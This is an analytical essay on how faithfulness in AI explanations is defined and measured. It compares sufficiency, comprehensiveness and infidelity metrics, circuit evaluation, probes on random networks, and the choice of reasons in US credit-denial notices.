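The terms are still unsettled. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports "faithfulness" for circuits containing 5% of the connections between components, and the scores for the same circuit change considerably when the test sentences use another construction or order of names. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that researchers often consider a circuit faithful if it is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, but that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient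 at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. Yet the survey's own evaluation scheme separates "attribution faithfulness" from necessity and sufficiency, and uses it to mean the agreement between attributions and observed effects, which is close to what the infidelity metric measures.

| What the researcher measures | Tests on inputs | Wang and colleagues | Barez and colleagues, evaluation scheme |
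|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of the named part alone | Sufficiency (low is good) | Faithfulness (a small gap is good) | Sufficiency (high is good) |
| Performance without the named part | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | One case of completeness | Necessity (high is good) |
| Match between attribution numbers and observed effects | Infidelity (low is good) | No equivalent | Attribution faithfulness (close agreement is good) |

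The GPT-2 circuit's 87% is thus a faithfulness result in one column and a sufficiency result in another, so comparing "faithfulness" across papers requires checking each paper's formula.

### Is sufficiency part of faithfulness?

DeYoung and colleagues count sufficiency as a measure of faithfulness, and say that rationales should by definition be sufficient for a prediction. They also call the best way to measure faithfulness "an open question". Whether sufficiency is a measure of faithfulness depends on what the explanation is meant to show.

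If the claim is "these words were enough", then sufficiency is part of faithfulness, because a sufficiency test checks whether the claim is true. How the researcher removed the other words and how closely the remaining text resembles the model's training data affect the quality of the test, but not its relevance.

Most readers probably take a rationale to mean that the model *used* these words, which is a different claim. Sufficiency is not very strong evidence for it. A program might read a review from left to right, stop at the first word of praise and report 95% confidence. Given "superb and moving", it stops at "superb". "Moving" still passes the sufficiency test, because the program would report 95% for "moving" alone. "Superb", the only word of praise the program read, fails the comprehensiveness test, because after its deletion the program reads on and finds "moving". This program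 gives the same output as model A for every input. If model A always reads both words, it uses different words from the program, but no test that only edits inputs and compares outputs can distinguish the two.

According to Wang and colleagues, the backup heads in GPT-2 don't normally copy the name to the output and do so only when the regular name movers are disabled. A small change in a deletion test may therefore reflect the repair that the deletion triggered. To find out which heads copied the name in the undamaged model, Wang and colleagues had to examine what the heads attended to and what they wrote.

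A good comprehensiveness score is stronger evidence that a model used a word than a good sufficiency score is. If deleting the word lowers the model's confidence, and the drop isn't caused by the strangeness of the edited text, then the model must have been responding to that word. A good sufficiency score shows only that the word could have been enough to produce the decision. A bad score on either test is weak evidence that the word wasn't used. Model B used "superb" even though the word wasn't sufficient, and the left-to-right program used it even though deleting it made no difference.

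Sufficiency can also be an aim in its own right. An engineer who wants a smaller network, or a reader who wants the shortest passage that supports a verdict, needs a part that is enough on its own, and may not care whether the full model worked the same way. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) pursues this aim for images. It finds a mask that hides most of the picture behind noise, computed for each image to keep the result close to familiar inputs, and has the classifier predict from what remains. The mask is faithful to that prediction by design, but it may not explain the prediction from the whole picture. The paper tests this separately by adding or removing pixels in order of importance and tracking the output. The masks outperformed a simple method that covers parts of the image and records the fall in the output, but only after about 20%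 of the pixels had changed.

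## The view that the target must be defined before anything is measured

An explanation, whether a word, a mask or a circuit, can pass one test and fail another when nobody has defined what it should show. Some researchers conclude that the field works in the wrong order, and that it should formally state what makes an explanation correct before building methods or metrics.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) objects to "algorithm-first" development, which means inventing a method and then showing that it gives useful-looking results on selected datasets. One of its examples is LIME, whose inventors never defined which words or symptoms it should highlight. Importance is therefore whatever the algorithm outputs, and no result could count as a mistake. Other researchers have proposed axioms, such as the rule that an input gets a score of zero if the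 network's function does not depend on it. That rule can catch a broken method, but it doesn't determine what scores the other inputs should get.

Suppose a method's score on an explanation metric rises from 0.6 to 0.7. To call this progress, a researcher has to name some property that the new explanations have more of. If the property is only "whatever this metric computes", then every metric can show progress, however arbitrary its formula, and two metrics that disagree can both show it. Haufe and colleagues note that when metrics disagree, developers can choose the one that makes their own method look faithful.

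Neural networks improved for years while theory lagged behind, which is an obvious objection to defining the target first. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, answer that engineers could measure improvements in predictive performance. For example, they could check whether a classifier gave the right label. Research on explanations has no equivalent measure, so Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues expect further methods to add to the confusion.

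They also surveyed 617 papers from three large machine-learning conferences, using a language model to answer yes/no questions about what each paper claimed. About 77% mainly proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% claimed to define explainability or interpretability formally. These figures are rough, because the researchers checked only 25 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. A paper can define its faithfulness metric exactly without defining explainability, so the 11% figure probably understates how much of what it measures the field has defined.

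In a second survey, of 34 researchers and practitioners, 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and only 12 used quantitative metrics. Moshkovitz and colleagues infer that people ignore the metrics because nobody has shown that these metrics matter for real work, and describe some as "mathematically precise but practically meaningless". But the survey didn't establish why most respondents didn't use metrics. Respondents most often chose an explanation method because it was easy to implement, and convenience might explain their neglect of metrics too.

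### A useful input with no relation to the outcome

A small example from Haufe's group supports the case for definitions better than the surveys do. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest form of it. A model must predict z, which is either 1 or −1, and η is random noise unrelated to z.

first input: x₁ = z + η

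second input: x₂ = η

best model: x₁ − x₂ = z

The first input is a noisy measurement of z, and the second alone contains no information about z. Together they determine z exactly, because the model uses the second to subtract the noise from the first. Statisticians call x₂ a *suppressor variable*, an input that improves predictions although it has no statistical relation to the outcome.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a medical version, in which a disease is equally common in both sexes but the normal level of its marker differs between them. Suppose healthy women have a level of 10, healthy men have 13, and the disease adds 3. A patient with a level of 13 could then be an ill woman or a healthy man. A model that also receives the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose every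 patient correctly.

Whether sex is "important" here depends on what the word means.

| Possible meaning of "important" | Sex | Marker level |
|---|---|---|
| The disease is more common at some values of this input than at others | No | Yes |
| Editing this entry alone can change the model's output | Yes | Yes |
| Changing this in the patient would cure or cause the disease | No | No |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness do not distinguish these meanings. Suppose half the patients are women, half of each sex are ill, and the model gives the best probability estimate possible from the entries it receives. For an ill woman with a marker level of 13, it puts the probability of disease at 100% with both entries and 50% with either one alone. Sex and the marker therefore each score 0.5 on both metrics. A clinician who took these scores as evidence about the disease would conclude that sex matters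 as much as the marker.

The 2023 paper derives the same result for pixel flipping, a deletion test that researchers often use on images. Its authors delete an input by setting its weight in the model to zero, then measure how much the average squared error rises. In the example with z and η, deleting x₂ leaves the prediction z + η, so the error rises from 0 to the variance of the noise. Deleting x₁ leaves −η, and the error rises to that variance plus 1. If the variance is 4, the first input scores 5 and the second scores 4. The noisier the measurement, the closer the scores get in relative terms. When the two inputs share only part of their noise, the second input's score is

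α²c²s₁²

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs, s₁ is the standard deviation of the noise in the first, and α is a scaling factor. For a noisy first input, the score is zero only if the correlation is zero.

Haufe and colleagues therefore propose a formal requirement, the statistical association property, under which a method may give an input non-zero importance only if that input is statistically associated with the outcome. LIME and several gradient methods fail this requirement in the suppressor example. Pattern, which scores each input by how strongly it varies with the model's output, passes. The model's diagnosis does not vary with sex across all patients, so Pattern gives sex a score of zero. Defining the requirement precisely thus revealed a fault in existing methods and at least one other method that avoids it.

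The deletion scores are still correct about the model, which does use the patient's sex. Haufe and colleagues reply that people usually want to know more than whether a model uses an input. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, a regulator needs to know whether the model exploits a link between sex and job performance or removes the effect of sex from some other input. A deletion score can be high in either case, so the regulator can't use it to tell them apart. The example therefore shows that "importance" is too vague to be a target, but not that statistical association is the right replacement.

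### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general proposal, which covers circuits and other explanations of a network's internals as well as attributions. The paper is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places in the brain without correcting for chance matches.

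Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate, as a statistician treats a poll. A pollster states which quantity the poll estimates, whether the data can settle its value, and how large the error may be. For explanations, the researcher has to fix three things:

- the *queries*, which are the questions about the model that the explanation should answer, with a weight for each
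- the *admissible explanations*, such as all circuits of a certain kind or all lists of one number per word
- the *discrepancy*, which is a rule for how wrong an answer is

An explanation's overall error is then an average:

error of an explanation = weighted average over the queries of the discrepancy between its answer and the true answer

Infidelity fits this scheme. The queries are the edits to the input, the admissible explanations are lists of numbers, and the discrepancy is the squared difference between the predicted and observed drops in output. The minimum infidelity of 0.0225 for the "superb and moving" review is an example of what Méloux and colleagues call the *residual risk*. They want researchers to report it because a high value means even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the model poorly.

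A low error isn't enough either, because several explanations may share it. Méloux and colleagues call a task *identifiable* if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore. Their example is a tiny network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. If the only query is how the output depends on X, three circuits have zero error: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring smaller circuits still leaves A and B tied, and no neutral rule can choose between them because swapping them doesn't change the network.

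Further queries break the tie. Suppose the researcher forces A to be 1 while X is 0. The network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0 because it treats A as irrelevant. Forcing B to be 1 refutes the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. Under the original query, the researcher could have declared either small circuit a perfect explanation, and readers couldn't tell how little that meant unless the researcher stated the queries. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. If the task isn't identifiable, Méloux and colleagues want the researcher to report the whole set of tied explanations instead of picking one.

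### Plausible explanations of untrained networks

A network with random weights is the modern counterpart of the dead salmon. It has learned nothing, so any account of what it has learned must be false. Méloux and colleagues list earlier studies in which standard methods produced such accounts. Maps of important pixels still looked plausible after researchers randomised the network's weights. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activity as a small number of active features, found features that seemed meaningful in untrained language models. Researchers have also found circuits in random networks.

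Their own experiments concern probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a property from a network's internal activity. They trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activity in each layer of BERT, then repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. To compare the two, they calculated

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

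A small p means that random networks rarely match the trained one. The probe did far better than guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but it did not do significantly better on any layer than it did on the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, it did significantly better than on the random networks only in the middle layers.

A probe on a random network can succeed because random layers scramble the words without erasing them. Méloux and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that the other layers contain no grammatical information. They conclude only that guessing is the wrong baseline for a claim about what the network has computed. But in a test of whether a language model encodes where places are in the world, the trained network's final layers clearly beat the new baseline of networks with random layers.

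This also supports stating the target first, though in a slightly different way from the suppressor example. Nobody disputes how to compute a probe's accuracy, but an accuracy of, say, 80% can be good evidence that a layer contains a property and no evidence that training put it there. For methods other than probes, the evidence comes from the studies that Méloux and colleagues cite. Those studies show that a method can produce false explanations, but not how often it does so on trained networks.

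### When the claim is stronger than the evidence

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers who leave the target open until they write up their results often measure one *estimand* and imply another in the paper. An estimand is the statistical term for the quantity that would answer the researcher's question if someone could compute it exactly.

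| What the researcher found | What the researcher claims | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit that reproduces a behaviour | This is *the* circuit for the behaviour | Other circuits may reproduce it too |
| A probe that reads a concept from a layer | The model computes with the concept | The rest of the network may not use it |
| A component that is enough for a behaviour | The behaviour needs this component | Another pathway may also be enough |
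| An effect on the tested prompts | A mechanism that works in general | The effect may vanish on other prompts |
| A set of features with a low error | The model's true features | Other sets may have the same error |

The GPT-2 circuit, with its backup heads, shows why the first and third rows matter.

Joshi and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sort claims into three levels, and evidence for a claim at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. They use the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If activity in one layer predicts refusals, the two are associated. If editing that activity changes how often the chatbot refuses, the activity affects refusals. The third level concerns a single case, such as whether a certain change in the activity would have made the chatbot refuse a particular harmful prompt that it answered. Claims at this level need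 still stronger evidence.

Joshi and colleagues had a language model rate 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often a claim could be read as stronger than its method supported. The model judged that 53.5% of the claims could, and in papers on circuits the average was 64%. But when the same model repeated the ratings with a fixed prompt, the overall figure was 41.9%. Seven language models also agreed less on how strongly the claims were worded than the researchers had required in advance. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that the findings themselves are untrustworthy. It does suggest that readers often can't tell from the wording which quantity a paper has measured.

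### Precise definitions that miss the point

Stating a target doesn't guarantee that it is a good one. Moshkovitz and colleagues praise counterfactual explanations for their clear goal of finding the smallest change to the input that would alter the prediction. For the ill woman with a marker level of 13, changing "female" to "male" turns the diagnosis from ill to healthy, which meets that goal but doesn't help her. Lowering her marker level to 10 also changes the diagnosis, but it would treat a symptom rather than the disease. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that such an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still useless, such as advice to change one's age. Haufe and colleagues count counterfactual explanations among the methods that wrongly give importance to suppressors. The two groups both demand definitions, yet they judge one of the field's best-defined methods quite differently.

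The statistical association property has its own problem, because it can rule out features that matter only in combination. Suppose two gene variants are each carried independently by half the population, and a disease strikes everyone who has exactly one of them and no one else. Half of those with the first variant are ill, and so are half of those without it. The same is true of the second variant. Neither variant is associated with the disease on its own, so a method that satisfies the property cannot call either one important, although together they determine who is ill. Real interactions rarely cancel out this neatly, but Haufe and colleagues name discovering interacting genetic factors as one purpose for which explanations need this property. The group was more cautious in its earlier papers, where it called the definition "preliminary" and "tentative".

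Researchers can't use mathematics to settle which definition to adopt. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can readily prove a formalization correct, and recommend that teams from several professions seek a consensus on what users need. Their remedy for a lack of agreement thus depends on reaching agreement at an earlier stage. Méloux and colleagues say that no choice of queries, admissible explanations and discrepancy is correct apart from a research purpose, and that their framework doesn't stop anyone from choosing the three so that a favoured explanation scores best. Researchers have to base the choice on something other than mathematics, perhaps the intended use or experience with earlier metrics that failed. The argument for definitions therefore shows that a higher score shouldn't be read as progress when nobody has said what the score is evidence of, but it doesn't show that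 the definition must be final before measurement starts.

The best argument for defining importance explicitly is that other people can then criticize the definition. The objection about the two genes was possible only because Wilming and colleagues had written down what they meant by importance. If LIME's notion of importance is just whatever LIME computes, no comparable example could refute it.

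A stated choice also makes some kinds of favouritism easier to see. Méloux and colleagues prove that if at least one admissible explanation answers every query exactly, a researcher can't make one explanation the unique winner by dropping awkward queries, since removing queries never reduces the number of perfect explanations. But a researcher can produce a unique winner by narrowing the list of admissible explanations. In the network with two copies of the input, excluding circuits that contain B leaves A alone as the only perfect explanation. A reader can object to this only if the paper says which circuits the researcher left out.

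## The view that the use of an explanation decides which metric is right

If we can't use mathematics to choose between definitions of a good explanation, we might be able to use the explanation's purpose. Shanklin and colleagues develop this idea for rationales and attributions. They argue that faithfulness metrics conflict mainly because the general requirement that an explanation be accurate about the model leaves several choices open. Anyone who adopts a metric makes those choices, and has to justify them by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

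### Three sources of disagreement

Shanklin and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on measurement in the social sciences, which fitness tests can illustrate. Two coaches may disagree about the *concept* of fitness, because one thinks it means good health and the other thinks it means athletic performance. Coaches who agree that it means performance may still *specify* it differently, one by a sprint and the other by a marathon. And two coaches timing the same sprint may get different results because one *instrument*, a stopwatch, is faulty. A better stopwatch would settle only the last dispute. Runners will still rank differently in the sprint and the marathon however accurately they are timed, so the choice of test depends on which race the athlete is training for.

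To find out which kind of disagreement separates faithfulness metrics, Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight of them in a common form with three components:

- the *comparisons*, which are the altered inputs that the researcher sets beside the original
- the *assessment*, which is the rule for what counts as a favourable response from the model
- the *aggregation*, which is the way the researcher combines all the results into one score

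A specification is a particular choice of all three. Each rewritten metric ranks every pair of explanations the same way the original does. The eight metrics fall into three families.

| Family | Metric | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | A chosen set of edits | The attribution predicts the change in output | Mean |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features replaced | Groups with higher attributions cause larger falls | Correlation |
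| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Rationale deleted | Output falls | One comparison |
| Dependence | Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked features altered, in growing groups | Output falls | Mean |
| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features | Random noise added to top-ranked features | Output moves in either direction | Mean |
| Retained support | Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | Output stays high | One comparison |
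| Retained support | Insertion score | Top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred image, in growing groups | Output is high | Mean |
| Retained support | Prediction gap on unimportant features | Random noise added to all other features | Output hardly moves | Mean |

Changing one component of a metric can reverse how it rates an explanation. Suppose altering the named features raises a model's confidence from 0.70 to 0.90. A metric that rewards falls in confidence gives this explanation −0.20, which is worse than the score for naming features that do nothing. A metric that rewards movement in either direction gives it +0.20. Someone could reasonably want to know which features supported the output, which the first metric measures, or which features influenced it in either direction, which the second measures.

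Faulty instruments can't explain these differences, because the metrics would define different quantities even if researchers could compute each one perfectly. For the invented four-feature function, the metrics gave three different winners without any noise. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that some choices, such as what to substitute for a deleted feature, may be a question of specification in one setting and of instruments in another.

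Shanklin and colleagues' argument that the dispute isn't about the concept of faithfulness is weaker. They point out that all eight metrics judge accuracy by the same standard, the model's outputs on the original input and on altered ones. But their framework admits only metrics that use this standard, so they could not have found one that rejects it. In the earlier example of the left-to-right program, someone who thinks a faithful explanation must name the words the program actually read would reject all eight metrics. Shanklin and colleagues describe this as what a rival concept of faithfulness would look like. They limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models, and it may well be right about the metrics people use there, but it doesn't show that everyone who asks for faithfulness wants the same thing.

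### An explanation doesn't fix its own claim

Shanklin and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on the eight metrics. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate. As the "superb" example showed, a rationale may mean that the output depended on the selected words or that those words were enough to produce it. Similarly, an attribution's numbers may be meant to predict what happens when someone edits each input, only to rank the inputs, or to pick out the top few. The requirement of faithfulness is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the claim, and Shanklin and colleagues think the explanation's purpose and use determine what it is.

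Underlining in a contract works the same way. A lawyer might underline a sentence to mark it as important or to mark it for removal, and nobody can say whether the underlining is correct without knowing which. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) similarly separates evidence from interpretation. In its account, evidence has no meaning until somebody interprets it.

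The argument shows that someone must specify what an explanation claims, but researchers could do this by convention instead of deriving the claim from the explanation's use. They could agree to treat every attribution as a prediction of the effect of deleting each input, or adopt the statistical association property that Haufe and colleagues propose, and then hold every explanation to that standard however people use it. The best objection to a universal convention is that readers may not know about it and will keep interpreting explanations in their own way.

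### The story that readers supply

Jacovi and Goldberg made that reason central to their follow-up paper. They draw on psychology to distinguish the causal chain behind a decision from the intentions people attribute to it. If a translation system keeps rendering "doctor" in the masculine, users may conclude that it believes all doctors are men, although it contains no explicit beliefs. Similarly, people who see highlighted words supply a story about how the model came to highlight them. Jacovi and Goldberg call a faithful explanation *aligned* if the model's behaviour fits the story readers supply.

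They describe two such stories for highlighted text. In the *summary* story, the model picked out the important parts without a verdict in mind and then decided from those parts alone. In the *evidence* story, it decided from the whole text and then picked out words that support the decision. The story affects which metric is suitable. A summary should contain all the information that informed the decision, so a reader who believes the summary story has reason to care about comprehensiveness as well as sufficiency. Evidence only has to support the decision, so leaving out other evidence is not a fault.

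As the "Iran" and word-position examples showed, the usual training for two-part models, in which a selector passes words to a predictor, guarantees neither story, even though these models appear to fit the summary story. Jacovi and Goldberg also tested for another signal that no reader would look for. On the same news dataset, they trained a classifier on little more than a text's length and its number of punctuation marks and capital letters. The classifier predicted one model's decision correctly 41.4% of the time from the counts for the full articles, and 47.7% of the time from the counts for the highlighted words alone. Highlighting had therefore made the counts more informative about the decision, whether or not the predictor used them.

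Their alternative reverses the order. The predictor decides from the full text, a selector then proposes some words, and a final step checks that the predictor gives the same verdict on those words alone. This guarantees that the selected words support the verdict, but not that they are complete. To make the evidence useful, they ask why the model chose one answer over another. In one example, a model put an article about faulty Siemens phones under science and technology when it belonged under business. The model classified the article correctly without the headline, but adding back any one of three pieces of the headline, such as "Siemens", restored the mistake, which shows a developer where to look for the bug.

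Shanklin and colleagues accept most of this but also ask whether readers are entitled to the claim they read into an explanation. A loan applicant may take the reasons listed in a rejection notice to mean "fix these and you will get the loan". A metric that tested for this would be testing a promise no bank has made. But if nearly everyone reads the notice that way, the bank can hardly ignore it.

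### Why the bank refused the loan

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Under the official interpretation of the rules, the stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not omit any principal reason. A 2022 circular from the consumer finance regulator confirmed that this duty covers complex algorithms. The regulator withdrew the circular in 2025, but the rules still stand.

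Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for the method. They start from an approved applicant's profile, called the reference, and change its factors one at a time to the rejected applicant's values, recording how much each change raises the predicted risk. Each rise can depend on the order of the changes, so they average it over all possible orders. This average is the factor's *Shapley value*, and the notice lists the factors with the largest Shapley values.

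They measure risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of default. Adding 4 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of default by about 55.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, this procedure ranks notices exactly as a version of faithfulness correlation would. The researcher resets groups of factors to the reference values and correlates the fall in risk with the share of the notice's named factors that each group contains. If there are m factors, each group of t factors gets a weight proportional to

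1 / (number of groups of that size × t × (m − t))

With four factors, a group of one or three therefore counts twice as much as a group of two. So the bank's method for producing explanations contains an implicit metric, which the purpose of the notice may or may not justify.

Their example has four factors. A short credit history and high utilization (using a large share of the available credit) together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. History adds nothing in the half of the orders where it changes before utilization, and 4 in the half where it changes after, so its Shapley value is 2. Utilization has the same value. A notice with two reasons therefore names late payments and inquiries.

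Yet resetting utilization alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than resetting either named factor. The applicant has no reason to check the utilization figure, even if it was a reporting error.

Ranking factors by what each would achieve alone doesn't solve the problem either. Applying their numbers to whole notices gives a different winner under each of three rules.

| Factors named in the notice | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of the falls from resetting each alone | Fall from resetting both |
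|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | **5.5** | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| History, utilization | 4 | **8** | 4 |
| Utilization, late payments | 5 | 7 | **7** |

History and utilization rank first in the middle column because that column counts the same 4 points twice. An applicant who fixed both would gain less than one who followed the bank's notice. The last column gives each notice's comprehensiveness, and replacing utilization with history there would not change the result.

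Shanklin and colleagues add their own counterexample, in which a penalty applies if *either* of two factors is bad. As with the two words in model A, a metric that resets factors one at a time gives no credit to either. If the penalty is 4 points, each factor again has a Shapley value of 2. Two values of 2 could therefore mean that the applicant needs to fix only one factor or both, and a bare list of reasons doesn't show which.

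### What the setting settles and what it leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues look for justification in what the explanation is meant to explain, what the rules require, and what purposes the notice serves. Congress wanted these notices to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must give reasons are less likely to discriminate. It also wanted them to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors.

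All three are relevant to the choice of reference. The notice explains why the bank refused this applicant instead of approving them, so the reference should represent the standard for approval. The official interpretation describes a method that compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. An applicant who wants to qualify needs to know where they fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers allow such a reference, but their example uses a profile at a favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

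This choice can change the stated reason. Suppose every $1,000 of income lowers the log-odds by 0.05 and every missed payment raises them by 0.5. The applicant earns $30,000 and has missed three payments. A borderline approved applicant earns $35,000 and has missed one, so income accounts for 0.25 and missed payments for 1. The 75th-percentile applicant earns $80,000 and has missed none, so income accounts for 2.5 and missed payments for 1.5. A notice based on the first comparison would list missed payments as the main reason, and one based on the second would list income, though both describe the same model correctly.

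The notice's purpose supports the borderline reference more firmly than the law does. The official interpretation also accepts a comparison with the average of *all* applicants and doesn't require any single method, so a lender who used that average would comply.

The rules don't settle how to treat joint effects. They forbid leaving out a principal reason but don't define "principal" for factors that work together, and a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The Shapley ranking divides a joint effect, which avoids counting it twice, but the aim of helping applicants find the most consequential error is a reason against that ranking. Shanklin and colleagues don't choose between these considerations, and they leave the other two components, the assessment and the aggregation, for later work. So even with a statute, an official interpretation and a recorded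 legislative purpose, the use of the explanation gave good grounds for one choice and left the rest unsettled, and most explanations come with much less guidance.

### Do people want different things in different settings?

The view would matter little in practice if everyone wanted the same properties from an explanation for every task. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked 35 experts, and 32 crowd workers who owned financial assets, to rate the importance of 12 properties of an explanation from 1 to 5. The experts considered up to six tasks, such as auditing a model or making a decision with its help, and the crowd workers considered five.

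Priorities changed with the task. Completeness, or covering everything the model uses, averaged 4.28 for auditing but 3.34 for decision support. When people wanted to judge what a system could do, ease of understanding scored 4.24 and faithfulness 4.10, while for auditing faithfulness was clearly first at 4.66. The subject area, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, made no significant difference to the experts' ratings, but this is weak evidence of no effect because each expert saw only one of five areas, or about seven experts per area.

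Faithfulness still came first overall, at 4.31, so the survey doesn't support dropping it for uses that seem not to need it. The survey also can't show that different uses need different *faithfulness metrics*, since participants rated a single property, defined as being truthful to how the AI gives recommendations. It supports the weaker claim that the importance of faithfulness relative to other properties depends on the task. Liao and colleagues warn that the samples were small and that people's opinions about imagined tasks may not match their behavior in real ones.

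### Developers who choose the flattering metric

If developers can choose a metric to suit the use of an explanation, they can also choose or describe that use in a way that justifies the metric they prefer. This is a serious worry when the people who give explanations and the people who receive them want different things. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call such settings adversarial and use loan refusals as their main example. A bank that expects a complaint benefits from an explanation that nobody can contest, while a company debugging its own model benefits from an accurate one.

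Bordt and colleagues show how much freedom the bank has in choosing an explanation. They applied four explanation methods to a 12-input model's prediction about one person. A method based on Shapley values gave a large role to the first input, whereas a method based on changes that would reverse the decision gave the largest role to the ninth. The bank can also vary a method's settings, the reference data and the precise shape of the model. It can do all this without falsifying anything because, they argue, a complicated model has no single correct internal reason that would expose a bad choice. A metric could limit the bank's freedom only if someone other than the bank chose the metric.

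Shanklin and colleagues can reply that they ask for a justification, and a preference for good scores isn't one. A bank that used the 75th-percentile profile because it led to blander reasons would have to explain why its notices don't describe the standard for approval. That reply works where the setting favours one answer, but not for joint effects, where a bank could compute the reasons both ways, keep the ones it preferred and give a respectable argument for either choice. Someone other than the bank, preferably a regulator, would have to choose before seeing the notices. Bordt and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that a society unwilling to give the bank any discretion should forbid opaque models for such decisions and require interpretable ones.

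Better reporting would at least make a self-serving choice easier to notice. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes a standard form to accompany every new metric for explainable AI (XAI). The metric's designers would state which property it targets, what it assumes, when it fails and how a method could score well without improving that property. If the metric conflicts with another, they would say which property takes priority in the intended setting and why. Shanklin and colleagues want researchers to report similar commitments.

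Gipiškis and Kurasova fill in a card for the deletion score, which tracks a model's output as the top-ranked features are removed. In the entry on gaming risk, they note that a method could score well by picking features whose removal produces out-of-distribution inputs. The card's form has no field for the formula or for whether a high or low score is better. Their example treats a high score as good, while Shanklin and colleagues describe the score as an area under a curve that should be small, so a reader who combined results from the two papers could rank the methods in reverse order.

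The form is also meant for people who introduce a metric, but people usually choose a flattering metric later, when they pick from existing ones. A developer can also fill in every field honestly and still have chosen the metric because it gives good scores. Gipiškis and Kurasova acknowledge that the card doesn't resolve disagreement about which properties explanations should have.

### Comparing methods across uses

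If every use has its own metric, the claim "method A is more faithful than method B" is incomplete unless it names the use, and researchers can't rank all methods on one leaderboard. This loss is limited because many uses will share a specification, the eight metrics vary only a few basic choices, and researchers can still compare methods within a use. If one method beats another under every specification that their likely uses could justify, it is better for all those uses, and researchers don't have to choose between the metrics.

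Alternatively, Liao and colleagues suggest scoring a method on each property and weighting the scores by the property's importance rating for a given task. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, method A might score 0.9 on ease of understanding and 0.4 on completeness, while method B scores 0.5 and 0.8. The importance ratings for ease of understanding are 4.07 for decision support and 3.60 for auditing, and those for completeness are 3.34 and 4.28. Using only these two properties, A scores higher for decision support (5.00 to 4.71) and B scores higher for auditing (5.22 to 4.95).

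A weighted sum is dangerous, though, because a high score on one property can make up for a low score on another. For decision support, faithfulness has a weight of 4.22, barely more than ease of understanding. An explanation that scores 0.3 on faithfulness and 0.9 on ease would therefore beat one that scores 0.7 on faithfulness and 0.4 on ease. Like the judge's explanation, the winner would be easy to follow but wrong about the model. A minimum score for faithfulness would prevent this, but someone would have to set the minimum and choose the faithfulness metric.

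Much research on explanations isn't aimed at a particular use yet. Someone who invents an attribution method can't know whether a bank, a hospital or a student will adopt it. They can still say what its numbers are supposed to measure and choose a metric that tests that claim. Later users can then check whether the claim is the one they need. In such cases the claim determines which metric is right, and the use is only one of several possible reasons for making that claim.

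### Circuits and chains of thought

Shanklin and colleagues leave out metrics that intervene on the model itself and the literature on whether chains of thought are faithful. Their argument about indefinite claims clearly applies to circuits, since Wang and colleagues needed separate criteria for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. The three components also apply, if the comparisons can include disabling parts of the network. Aggregation matters a great deal in the completeness test, where the GPT-2 circuit did well on random sets of disabled parts but badly on the worst set found by a search.

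The labels in a circuit are also claims about what its parts do. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss networks that answer a question by assembling named building blocks into a graph. The graph describes the computation exactly, yet other researchers called it unfaithful when a block didn't do what its name suggested. If a block called "find the dog" responds to grass, the graph is still accurate, but it misleads the reader. Calling a group of attention heads "name movers" carries the same risk, and a test that only compares outputs with and without those heads would not detect a wrong name.

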